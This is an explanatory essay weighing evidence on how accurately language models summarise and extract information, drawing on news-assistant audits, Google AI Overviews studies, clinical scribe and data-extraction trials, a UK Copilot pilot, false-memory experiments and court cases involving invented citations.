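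The 45% is a poor guide to summarising, though it is often quoted as the rate at which AI gets the news wrong. A firm that pastes in an article already knows the source, so most of the attribution problems disappear. The 20% is a better guide for that firm, but it still includes answers based on old or badly chosen articles.

Gemini also raised the average. The EBU found significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, if all four gave the same number of answers. The broadcasters who marked the answers compete with these assistants for readers, which is a reason to have others apply the same criteria, though journalists are well placed to spot a misreported story.

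Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, examined the summaries that Google shows above its search results. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, which produced 7,583 overviews. The model Grok 4.1 Fast split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages.

| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% |
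| Supported in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| Cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Not in the cited pages | 7.0% |

The researchers count the claims in the last three rows, 11% of the total, as unsupported. They label the largest of these groups "omitted", meaning that the claim is missing from the source, whereas an omission in a clinical note is something the note leaves out.

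Outright contradictions were much rarer. According to one overview, the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the mission would only loop around the Moon. When the cited pages disagreed with each other, for example about whether a film came out in 2023 or 2024, the overview may have been right.

The 7% is probably somewhat too high, because the pipeline didn't read pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social media. Overviews often cite these pages, and some may have supported claims that were counted as unsupported. Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98, including all 20 in each of the three unsupported categories. That is reassuring, but 20 correct verdicts out of 20 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 14% in that category.

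An average overview made 13 claims, so it contained about 1.4 unsupported ones. More credible sources wouldn't necessarily help, because Xu and colleagues found almost no relationship between the credibility of the cited sites and the share of supported claims. Sport accounted for 37% of the overviews in their sample, while only 74 overviews concerned health, where an unsupported claim could do more damage.

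The share of unsupported claims was three times as high on harder questions. Oumi, an AI company, gave Google the short factual questions from SimpleQA and found that the cited sources supported 67% of 4,876 claims. Most of the unsupported claims were in overviews that answered the question correctly (29% of all claims, against 4% in overviews with wrong answers).

The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that the linked pages failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers with Gemini 2, and 56% after Google switched to Gemini 3. According to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*, Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors. This is a reasonable objection to the accuracy figure, and Google's own researchers had to correct the questions for their version of the test. But an error in the reference answers doesn't change whether a cited page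 contains a claim.

A true claim with the wrong citation weakens the argument that sources make errors easier to find. A reader who follows the link finds no support for the claim, and has to search elsewhere to learn whether it is false or just badly cited. When one claim in nine is unsupported, this happens often enough to make checking slow.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which had marketed retrieval as a way to nearly eliminate hallucination. They wrote over 200 legal questions and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, and as incomplete if it was a refusal, missed the question or gave correct facts without a citation.

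The legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. Thomson Reuters' other product, Ask Practical Law AI, had a hallucination rate near the low end of the range, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete. At least two in five of its complete answers must therefore have been hallucinated, a higher rate than across all its answers.

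These results come from earlier products, and legal tools later scored higher than lawyers in Vals AI's October 2025 test. The reasons for the failures are less dated. Lexis+ AI, for example, described a constitutional standard for abortion cases that the Supreme Court had already overruled. A search that matches texts by similarity can easily return an overruled case, because it is still about the right subject.

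### Compared with human work

A hospital can interpret an AI system's error rate better if it knows how its doctors would have done with the same material. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 100 admissions at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that senior physicians found more inaccuracies in summaries that began as AI drafts than in those written by doctors.

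*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024) covers the notes that emergency doctors write when they pass a patient to another team. Several of the other studies also had some kind of human comparison:

| Material | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mock consultations (Asgari and colleagues) | Clinicians' notes from transcripts | Clinicians hallucinated slightly more and omitted less |
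| Hospital admissions (Small and colleagues) | Physicians' summaries | Physicians made fewer errors |
| Emergency handoffs (*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*) | Physicians' notes | Physicians scored 4.90 out of 5 for correctness, the model 4.52 |
| Medical articles (Peters and Chin-Yee) | Experts' summaries for doctors | Experts overgeneralised less |
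| Local government meetings (CJR) | The testers' own summaries | Most models won on short summaries, people on long ones |

People generally did better than the models, but not on everything. For the handoff notes, the gap in completeness was 0.16 points, less than half the gap in correctness. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* also cites a study in which the models' summaries of radiology reports and clinical records were as good as the experts' in 45% of cases, better in 36% and worse in the remaining 19%.

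*Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better* (Spangler, 2026) covers research at Stony Brook University that favoured AI over doctors for simple, concise care plans after a hospital stay. Patients may well prefer such plans, but a hospital would need counts of both hallucinations and omissions before concluding that the AI plans are safer.

The human writers in these comparisons also vary in skill and in how much time they had. The human summaries of medical articles came from specialists writing for other doctors at *NEJM Journal Watch*. A university press office might have exaggerated more. In Vals AI's first legal study, the lawyers left out about half of what the law firms wanted from a summary, so people omit things too.

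The error rates reported for the news answers, the AI Overviews and the hospital tool in seven hospitals have no human rate to compare them with, so it is unclear how much of each rate comes from a strict definition of error. When Maynez and colleagues marked every unsupported word in one-sentence news summaries, those written by BBC journalists contained unsupported words as often as the machine-written ones. If the EBU's reviewers had marked ordinary news reports by the criteria they used for the AI answers, without knowing who wrote them, they would surely have found some significant issues too. Nobody knows whether the rate would have been 5% or 30%.

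The Decoder points out that a search engine's AI answers should be compared with what people would have believed after reading the ordinary results. Similarly, a hospital deciding whether to replace its doctors' summaries needs to compare the tool's errors with the doctors' own. To estimate how much work correcting the tool's output will take, it needs only the number of errors per document. Correcting seven wrong facts among 60 takes the same work however many mistakes a doctor would have made.

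## Trials of people working with language models

A wrong fact only gets corrected if somebody notices it. The specialists in the expert reviews knew they were looking for errors, while a doctor signing the last note of the day mostly wants to finish. A trial of people working with a model therefore measures the finished work, after someone has read, edited or ignored the model's draft:

errors in the finished work = model's errors × share the person misses + errors the person adds

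Suppose a model makes ten errors in a report, and an editor catches eight but introduces a new one. The finished report has three errors. If a colleague working without the model would have made five, using the model led to a more accurate report, even though its draft had twice as many errors as the colleague's would have had. The time saved also depends on how long the draft takes to check. If it takes a minute to produce and half an hour to check, the model saves no time on a job that would take half an hour without it.

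A trial of people working with a language model needs a comparison group that does the same work without it. Ideally, researchers choose at random who gets the model, because people who volunteer to use it may be more enthusiastic or better at using it.

### Extracting data for systematic reviews

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared two methods of data extraction within six ongoing systematic reviews. In one group, people extracted the data from 63 studies in the traditional way. In the other, a version of Claude extracted the data first and a person checked it. Adjudicators assessed the results without knowing which method had produced them.

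| | Claude, then a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

There were 9,341 items, or about 148 per study, so a typical study had about 13 errors with the model and 16 without it. About four of those errors were major with either method. The bigger gain was in time, with a median of 41 minutes saved per study.

The 9.0% consists of errors that remained after a person had checked Claude's work. Missed items were the most common error in both groups. With the model, precision was 98.9% but recall was 89.4%, so a reviewer who checked just the filled-in values would have found few errors. Gartlehner and colleagues caution that classifying errors required subjective judgement and that time was hard to record consistently. They also don't describe the groups as randomised.

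Checking can take far longer than extraction. *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* reports an average of 4.5 minutes per article for the model alone, 64.5 minutes with human verification and about 240 minutes for people working without the model. The model with verification still saved nearly three hours per article, much more than in the six reviews, perhaps because the manual process was so slow.

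Randomised evidence is more limited. In the trial described in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, people extracted data from papers on emerging infectious diseases with and without a model. They took an average of 27.5 minutes with the model and 34.5 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy was 100% in both conditions, which the paper treats as a sign that the model is safe to use. That conclusion is much too strong, because it is based on nine items extracted with the model and 11 without. Nine correct answers out of nine are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 28%.

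### Notes of clinical visits

An AI scribe records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the note, which the doctor then edits. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles to use one of two scribes (Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla) or to work as usual. The trial lasted two months.

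Doctors using the AI scribe Nabla cut their average time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Doctors without a scribe also got faster, going from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds. The drop was therefore only 23 seconds larger with Nabla, but without a control group the full 41 seconds would have been credited to it. After statistical adjustment, Nabla cut writing time by 9.5% compared with the control group. DAX, another AI scribe, cut it by 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

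These are averages over all the doctors' work, but the doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits. If Nabla's whole saving came from the 29.5% of visits where doctors used it, it saved an average of nearly 80 seconds per visit there. The overall average of 23 seconds is the more useful figure for a clinic considering the software, because its own doctors may not use the scribe for every patient either.

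The trial is much less informative about errors. Doctors reported in a survey that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both scribes, most often omissions or wrong pronouns. The trial didn't measure an error rate for notes written in the usual way, so we can't tell whether the scribes made the records better or worse. Doctors also couldn't report errors they had missed.

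*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a longer trial, which the software company did not fund. It ran for 24 weeks with 66 practitioners, who started using the scribe at different, randomly assigned times. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the practitioners spent about 22 minutes less per day on notes. Average scores for different aspects of note quality ranged from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5. These scores are high, but they don't measure how many errors each note contained.

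A larger, non-randomised study found a similar time saving. It compared about 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians at five academic health systems. Users spent about 16 minutes less on documentation per eight-hour shift, according to MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* (2026). Only 32% of users used a scribe in more than half of their visits, but they had three times the reduction in documentation time, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. Practice may help, or the clinicians who gained most may have chosen to use the scribes most.

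Time saved on writing may also be spent on other tasks. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reported that documentation took up 36.3% of a simulated visit when clinicians wrote the notes themselves and 11.2% when they used an AI scribe. But the visits were not significantly shorter overall once the clinicians had reviewed and edited the notes.

Direct comparisons of note quality have produced conflicting results. MDLinx describes a study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same audio recordings, and the clinicians' notes were better on every measure, including accuracy and thoroughness. But *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from real appointments and found that the AI scribe's notes scored higher overall, with 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6 for the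 clinicians' notes. The AI scribe's notes were slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5) but more thorough (4.56 against 3.94).

The disagreement might be due to the conditions in which the clinicians wrote their notes. Someone writing from a recording can concentrate on the note, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to examine the patient and remember what was said. If so, the scribe helps because it keeps details that a doctor would forget, and it should help most where doctors are busiest. Eighteen pairs are too few to be sure.

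### Office tasks in a government department

The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers a wider range of work. From October to December 2024, the department gave staff 1,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Excel. Three hundred of the staff provided usable diaries, in which they recorded each use during one week and estimated how long the task would have taken without Copilot.

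By these estimates, drafting written documents saved the most time, at 1.3 hours per task. Summarising research saved 0.8 hours, summarising meetings 0.7 and analysing data 0.6. Scheduling took 0.6 hours longer with Copilot than without it. The popular claim is about reliability rather than speed, but here the most grounded tasks did not save the most time.

The order depends on how the department treated extra work. If someone did a task only because they had Copilot, or didn't use the output, the department counted all the time spent as a loss. Before this adjustment, summarising research saved slightly more time than drafting, at 1.6 hours against 1.5. It then fell below drafting, mainly because staff had summarised research they otherwise wouldn't have. Counting those summaries as a total loss seems harsh, since some may have been worth reading, but counting them as time saved would be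 worse.

Because people may misjudge how long their own work takes, the department also watched 11 staff do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. An analyst marked the results out of 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Time with Copilot | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising two reports | 4.0 | 2.5 | 12:37 | 41:34 |
| Writing an email | 4.3 | 4.0 | 7:30 | 7:43 |
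| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25:01 | 20:33 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 1.5 | 5.0 | 10:47 | 18:30 |

Staff with Copilot wrote more accurate summaries in less than a third of the time, which fits the popular claim very well. The spreadsheet results do not fit it, because Copilot users were slower and less accurate on a task that also gave them a source to work from but required calculation.

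Only two people did the summarising task without Copilot and three did it with Copilot, so one slow reader could account for much of the time difference. The other groups were just as small. The department warns that differences in skill may have affected the results, and uses these sessions to supplement the diaries. Copilot has also changed a lot since early 2025, particularly for spreadsheets, so the table is a better guide to how much results can vary between tasks than to which tasks suit Copilot now.

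The diaries also show that in 48% of cases where staff used Copilot to transcribe or summarise a meeting, they spent less time on quality assurance than they would have without it. Some interviewees admitted that they might not thoroughly review output they weren't going to share. When asked whether they had come across false or misleading information presented as fact, 22% of respondents said yes and 43% said no. Neither figure measures the hallucination rate, because someone who checks nothing would also answer no.

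The department found no robust evidence that the time savings raised productivity, although it collected little data on this. Colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement. Some users spent the time they saved on more demanding work, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

### When the task calls for judgement

Diagnosis is more open-ended than summarising a visit, because the doctor has to go beyond what the patient said. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 early-stage medical students. Some of the AI's explanations were correct and others were plausible but misleading, while a control condition had no explanation.

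Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, but correct ones did not significantly improve them. If that pattern held in practice, the AI could make diagnoses less accurate but not more accurate, even if it was rarely wrong. With 111 students, though, the trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Experienced doctors, who have seen more patients, might also be better at rejecting a bad explanation.

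Answering patients' messages also requires judgement. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of replies drafted by language models. Reviewers often rated the drafts at least as highly as clinicians' own replies. In pilots in working clinics, however, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. The drafts were longer than clinicians' own messages, and the time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden.

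High ratings for a draft are therefore a poor predictor of whether it will save people time. A clinician who knows what to tell the patient may type two sentences faster than they can read and correct six. Frequent editing means that clinicians read the drafts, but an edit to a message's tone doesn't show that they checked its facts.

### What reviewers miss

Many organisations have a "human in the loop" approve the model's output before it has any effect. This can work well. *For the record*, a review of software that turns clinical conversations into notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. But speech recognition often makes mistakes that look odd, such as a word that makes no sense in its sentence. Reviewers may find it harder to spot errors in a language model's fluent text.

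The same review notes that omissions are especially hard to spot. It also cites a simulation in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. The Los Angeles doctors spent that long on a whole note before they had Nabla, so careful editing could take up all the time the tool saves.

The NYU Langone study of hospital summaries found that starting from a model's draft can make the finished summary less accurate than one doctors write themselves.

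One possible reason is that reading an incorrect draft changes what the reviewer remembers. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested this with summaries of short videos rather than texts. People watched an animated clip in which a red car turned at a junction and hit a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign at the junction and others a yield sign (the American "give way"). After 24 to 48 hours, they read a summary of the clip and answered questions about what they had seen.

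When the summary was accurate, 83.6% of participants correctly remembered which sign had been there. When it named the wrong sign, only 44.8% did, which is worse than guessing between the two options. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that it made no difference whether participants believed an AI or a person had written the summary. People who were familiar with AI or distrusted it were no better protected.

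The two percentages fit a simple model. Suppose that a fixed share of people choose whichever sign the summary mentions, and the rest rely on their own memory. The difference between the conditions then gives the share who follow the summary:

83.6% − 44.8% = 38.8%

The other 61.2% would need to be right about 73% of the time, because 61.2% × 73% is about 44.8%. On this reading, about two in five people accepted the summary's version of something they had watched a day or two earlier.

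The researchers deliberately edited AI-written summaries to swap the details of the two clips, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues, who also misled people about stop and yield signs and got the same kind of effect. The new result is therefore not specific to language models. Any convincing but wrong account might do the same, though few organisations used to give their staff an automatic account of every meeting.

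Sim and colleagues also tested how often models make mistakes of their own. They had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarise both clips five times. Of the 20 summaries, 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian, and 12 added things that weren't in the video. These rates shouldn't be applied to summaries of documents, because the models may have failed to see the collision. The prompt also required at least 300 words about a 25-second clip, which probably encouraged padding.

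The models' most common serious error was therefore an omission, whereas the memory experiment tested a substituted detail. People who have watched a collision may well notice if a summary leaves it out. A wrong road sign is easier to accept because few viewers paid much attention to the real one.

Some evidence suggests that misleading summaries of written material have a similar effect. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an American experiment in which a chatbot's small falsehoods gave people more false memories. Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie* reports that those who received misleading AI summaries or chats also retained less of the true information from their reading and felt less confident about it.

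In the experiment with the car, participants couldn't watch the clip again, and nobody had asked them to look for errors. They were in a similar position to a doctor signing a note after the patient has left, or a manager approving the minutes of last week's meeting. A lawyer with the contract open beside the summary has a much better chance of catching an error, but still has to look in the right place. The people who checked Claude's extractions were supposed to verify them against the studies, and about one item in 11 was still wrong when they had finished.

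A summary's emphasis can also mislead readers. In an experiment covered by Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, people who read positive AI summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases, compared with 52.3% for people who read the original reviews. Someone checking each statement against the originals could approve such a summary without noticing that it had left out the lukewarm parts.

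### Habits, rare harm and newer models

The Los Angeles trial lasted two months and Afshar and Baumann's lasted 24 weeks, which may be too short for people's habits to settle. Over time, users could get better at spotting a model's typical mistakes, or they could stop looking for them. If reviewers become complacent, the finished work could get slightly worse even as the model improves. For example, if a model makes errors in ten of every 100 documents and reviewers catch 80% of them, two documents with errors remain. If a better model makes errors in only five but reviewers catch half, an average of 2.5 remain.

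Trials are also too small to measure rare but serious errors. Doctors in Los Angeles used the scribes in about 15,000 visits and reported one mild safety event. If serious harm occurred in one visit in 5,000, a trial of that size would have about a 5% chance of including no cases. At that rate, a health system with a million visits a year would have 200 cases. The trial also depended on someone connecting the harm to the scribe's error, and an allergy missing from a note might not hurt the patient until years later.

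All of these trials tested older models. Gartlehner and colleagues used Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, and both the scribes and Copilot date from late 2024. Current models would probably miss fewer items when extracting data and do much better with spreadsheets, so the error rates for people using a model are probably higher than they would be today. The results for people working alone should stay valid for longer, as should the evidence on memory, since Loftus found a similar effect in 1978. It is less clear how well people will check the output of newer models, because the remaining errors may be fewer but harder to spot.

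## Records of business use and of failures

Most trials last a few months and measure only what their designers planned to measure. Everyday use involves far more people but leaves patchier records. Surveys and samples of messages show what people ask language models to do, while court decisions and refunds show some of what goes wrong.

### What businesses use the models for

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms in the United States. Its *GenAI*, part of its guidance for 2026, draws on a survey of those firms and on contact with other regulators. The firms' top use of generative AI is "Summarization and Information Extraction", FINRA's term for shortening long texts and pulling particular names, relationships or important facts out of documents with no fixed format. Firms have mostly started with internal processes and information retrieval, where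 they hope to work more efficiently.

FINRA doesn't treat this use as safe. It defines a hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact, which could occur in a summary as easily as in an answer from memory. It suggests that firms test a model's privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy, then monitor its prompts and outputs. Monitoring may include storing logs, recording which model version was used and when, and having people check regularly for errors or bias. These are suggestions, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply to AI as to any other tool.

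Recording the model version is especially useful because a newer model can be less faithful to its sources, as Gemini 3 Pro was on Google's grounding test. If a supplier switches models and the summaries get worse, the firm will know which summaries to recheck. It should also store the source documents, because a reviewer needs them to find omissions and the prompt may not include them. Shaw (2026) reports in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that financial firms are using AI more than ever but that few have clear policies on human oversight.

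*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by economists at OpenAI and Harvard, draws on about 1.1 million conversations. According to Harvard, no one on the team saw what users had written. Writing was the most common use at work, making up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. National Review reports that about two-thirds of all writing messages asked ChatGPT to change text the user had supplied, and the rest asked for something new. If the same split holds at work, about 27% of work-related messages asked for changes to existing text and 13% for new text.

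These figures may only weakly support the idea that people prefer to use the models on existing text, because much of this work is editing, critiquing or translating, where the supplied text only partly determines the result. A letter, for example, can be edited well in many ways. Editing is also easier to check than summarising, since someone who asks ChatGPT to polish their own letter knows what it was supposed to say, while someone who asks for a summary often hasn't read the original.

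Writing also fell from 36% to 24% of messages over about a year, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. People were therefore moving towards asking questions they might once have typed into a search engine, a riskier use according to the popular claim.

Businesses that connect their own software to a model may also use it differently. *What ChatGPT Users Want* compares OpenAI's study with Anthropic's Economic Index, which found that these customers were much more likely than consumers to automate whole tasks. Claude's main use was computational and mathematical work. Much of that work is open-ended, but software can often test the results.

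Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. Analysing written language was the most common purpose. This category includes text-mining software that is much older than LLMs, so it is only a rough guide to how many firms use LLMs to summarise or extract information.

None of this is evidence that the models are accurate at their most popular tasks. People choose a tool partly based on the errors they notice, and they notice some kinds of error much more often than others. Suppose 5% of a firm's AI summaries contain a serious error and staff spot one in ten of those, so they see errors in 0.5% of summaries. If 2% of its AI-drafted emails contain a serious error and the senders spot every one, they see errors in 2% of emails. The summaries will seem four times as reliable, although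 they contain serious errors two and a half times as often.

A firm may also be right to use an inaccurate tool, for example to decide which of 500 reports to read in full. FINRA's ranking shows that firms find summarising and extraction useful, but it doesn't include an error rate for either.

### Court filings with invented citations

The most detailed public record of failures comes from the courts. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, was an injury claim against an airline. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

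Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has since collected thousands of similar cases from around the world. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives the total as 2,334 on 23 November 2026. The list grew quickly:

| Date | Cases listed |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
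| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The first two counts come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Charlotin was finding five or six new cases a day by that December, Ochsner reports in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists cases in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference and found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. An accusation from the other side is not enough, though Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. New entries come from referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

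An invented citation therefore reaches the list only if the person filing it misses it, an opponent or judge notices it, and it appears in a decision that Charlotin finds. In April 2026, for example, the large law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy court after opposing lawyers noticed invented and misquoted cases in a motion it had filed. If the firm had found the errors before filing, the case wouldn't have been on the list.

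Many of the entries in the total do not involve a punished lawyer. Vaquill, which sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October 2026 and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction, and 158 included a sum of money. The median sum was $3,000, although one was $110,204.

Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, points out that most Americans can't afford a lawyer, so people without one unsurprisingly rely on free or cheap AI tools. These people are also less able to check a citation. But entries for lawyers rose too, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and the count for 2026 had reached 361 by October.

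Banning ChatGPT wouldn't solve the problem for a law firm, because 30 to 40 of the 587 entries for lawyers named products sold to lawyers. ChatGPT was named most often, but in 466 entries the tool was unidentified or only implied. In one entry, a federal appeals court disqualified a lawyer who had used CoCounsel and refused payment for the time spent on the case. CoCounsel was one of the products that beat lawyers at summarising in Vals AI's first study.

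### Are there fewer invented citations now?

The list keeps growing, but the number of new cases per quarter seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. That seems plausible, since current models can search for cases instead of recalling them.

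But part of the fall is probably due to delays in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for the years before 2026. In mid-December 2025 the list had 690 cases, and another two weeks at six a day would have brought it to about 780. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin found about 160 of the older cases after 2025 ended. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

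Errors may also be getting harder to spot. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose filing attributed invented quotations to real cases. When told the quotations did not exist, the lawyer submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of what the courts had decided. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

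An inaccurate account of a real case is the same kind of error as an unfaithful summary. It takes longer to find than an invented case, because someone has to read the decision instead of just searching for its name. Such errors are scarce in the record. Of the 50 newest entries on the list in late April 2026, 43 included a case, exhibit or other item that was entirely invented, and the other seven involved only false quotations or misdescribed material, according to a count of the entries that Charlotin published. Models may misdescribe cases less often than they invent them, but opponents and judges may also miss many of the misdescriptions.

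*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) includes an even less visible kind of error, an argument that hurts the client. A brief could cite only real cases and describe them all correctly but leave out the one that would help the client most, and no judge would list that omission as a hallucination.

Different counting rules also produce different totals for the same country. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 confirmed and suspected UK cases by October 2026. A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported at least 25 cases in England and Wales that year with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian* (2026). The Bureau searched only published judgments, so it would have missed any case that settled before judgment.

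One of the Bureau's cases was a dispute between two Nigerian oil companies over $21 million. A barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. Checking whether the ruling existed would have taken a few minutes.

### Consultants' reports

In 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment of its A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government after admitting that it had used AI. The report reviewed an automated system for penalising people on welfare who miss their obligations. It cited academic works that didn't exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic at the University of Sydney noticed the errors, which included a book attributed to a colleague who had never written it.

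Deloitte corrected the references, and the government department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed. The invented references may have had little effect on the conclusions. It may also be that the conclusions never depended on the works the report cited, which would reasonably worry a client paying for research.

The errors did more harm than the refund reflects, because Deloitte and the department both had to spend time on the corrected version, and Deloitte's reputation suffered. For KPMG, the damage to its reputation is the more obvious loss. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026) describes errors that AI produced in a report about AI. The article also includes a warning from GPTZero that invented citations are increasing. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it benefits from that concern.

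Governments have made similar mistakes in their own documents. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations appeared in official or semi-official publications.

Cases like these fit the popular claim, because writing a long report is open-ended. But outsiders can check a report's references more easily than any other part of it. If Deloitte's model had misread the welfare agency's internal files, the academic in Sydney would have had no way to know.

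### Failures when condensing a text

In January 2025, Apple had to suspend a phone feature that used AI to combine news alerts into short notifications, which appeared under the name of the news organisation. One under the BBC's name falsely said that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. Another turned a *New York Times* alert about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, into a statement that he had been arrested.

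The second error shows that leaving out a few words can make a summary false, as when "Warrant issued for Netanyahu's arrest" is shortened to "Netanyahu arrested". The source was also very short, so document length does not explain the error. Apple's feature used a model small enough to run on a phone, and its error rate may have been much higher than a leading model's.

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and granted an interim injunction (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The summaries had wrongly described a publishing business as running subscription scams and operating under changing names. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 per violation if it repeats the claims, according to PPC Land.

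German courts had long protected search engines from this kind of liability because they only display what others have published. PPC Land gives three reasons why the Munich court didn't extend the protection to AI Overviews. The overviews are written in Google's own words, they contain claims found in none of the sources, and treating them as ordinary search results would leave victims without a legal remedy. When a false claim appears only in the overview, there is no website publisher to sue instead of Google.

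Google argued that people "can dig deeper and verify", but the court rejected this as a defence, according to The Decoder (2026). The ruling means that a company can't rely on readers to do the checking when a false statement harms somebody else, such as a publisher who is called a scammer and loses customers among people who don't click the links. It doesn't contradict the weak form of the popular claim, which rests on the same argument as Google's and holds that errors are easier to find when there is a source.

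According to Security Management, Google said that it would appeal and that the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews are accurate. Both sides could be right on the facts, since a summary can defame someone even if most others are accurate. The injunction is an interim order under German law, so it doesn't settle the question elsewhere. Firms that publish AI summaries about named people or businesses should still plan for the possibility that a court will treat the summaries as the firm's own statements.

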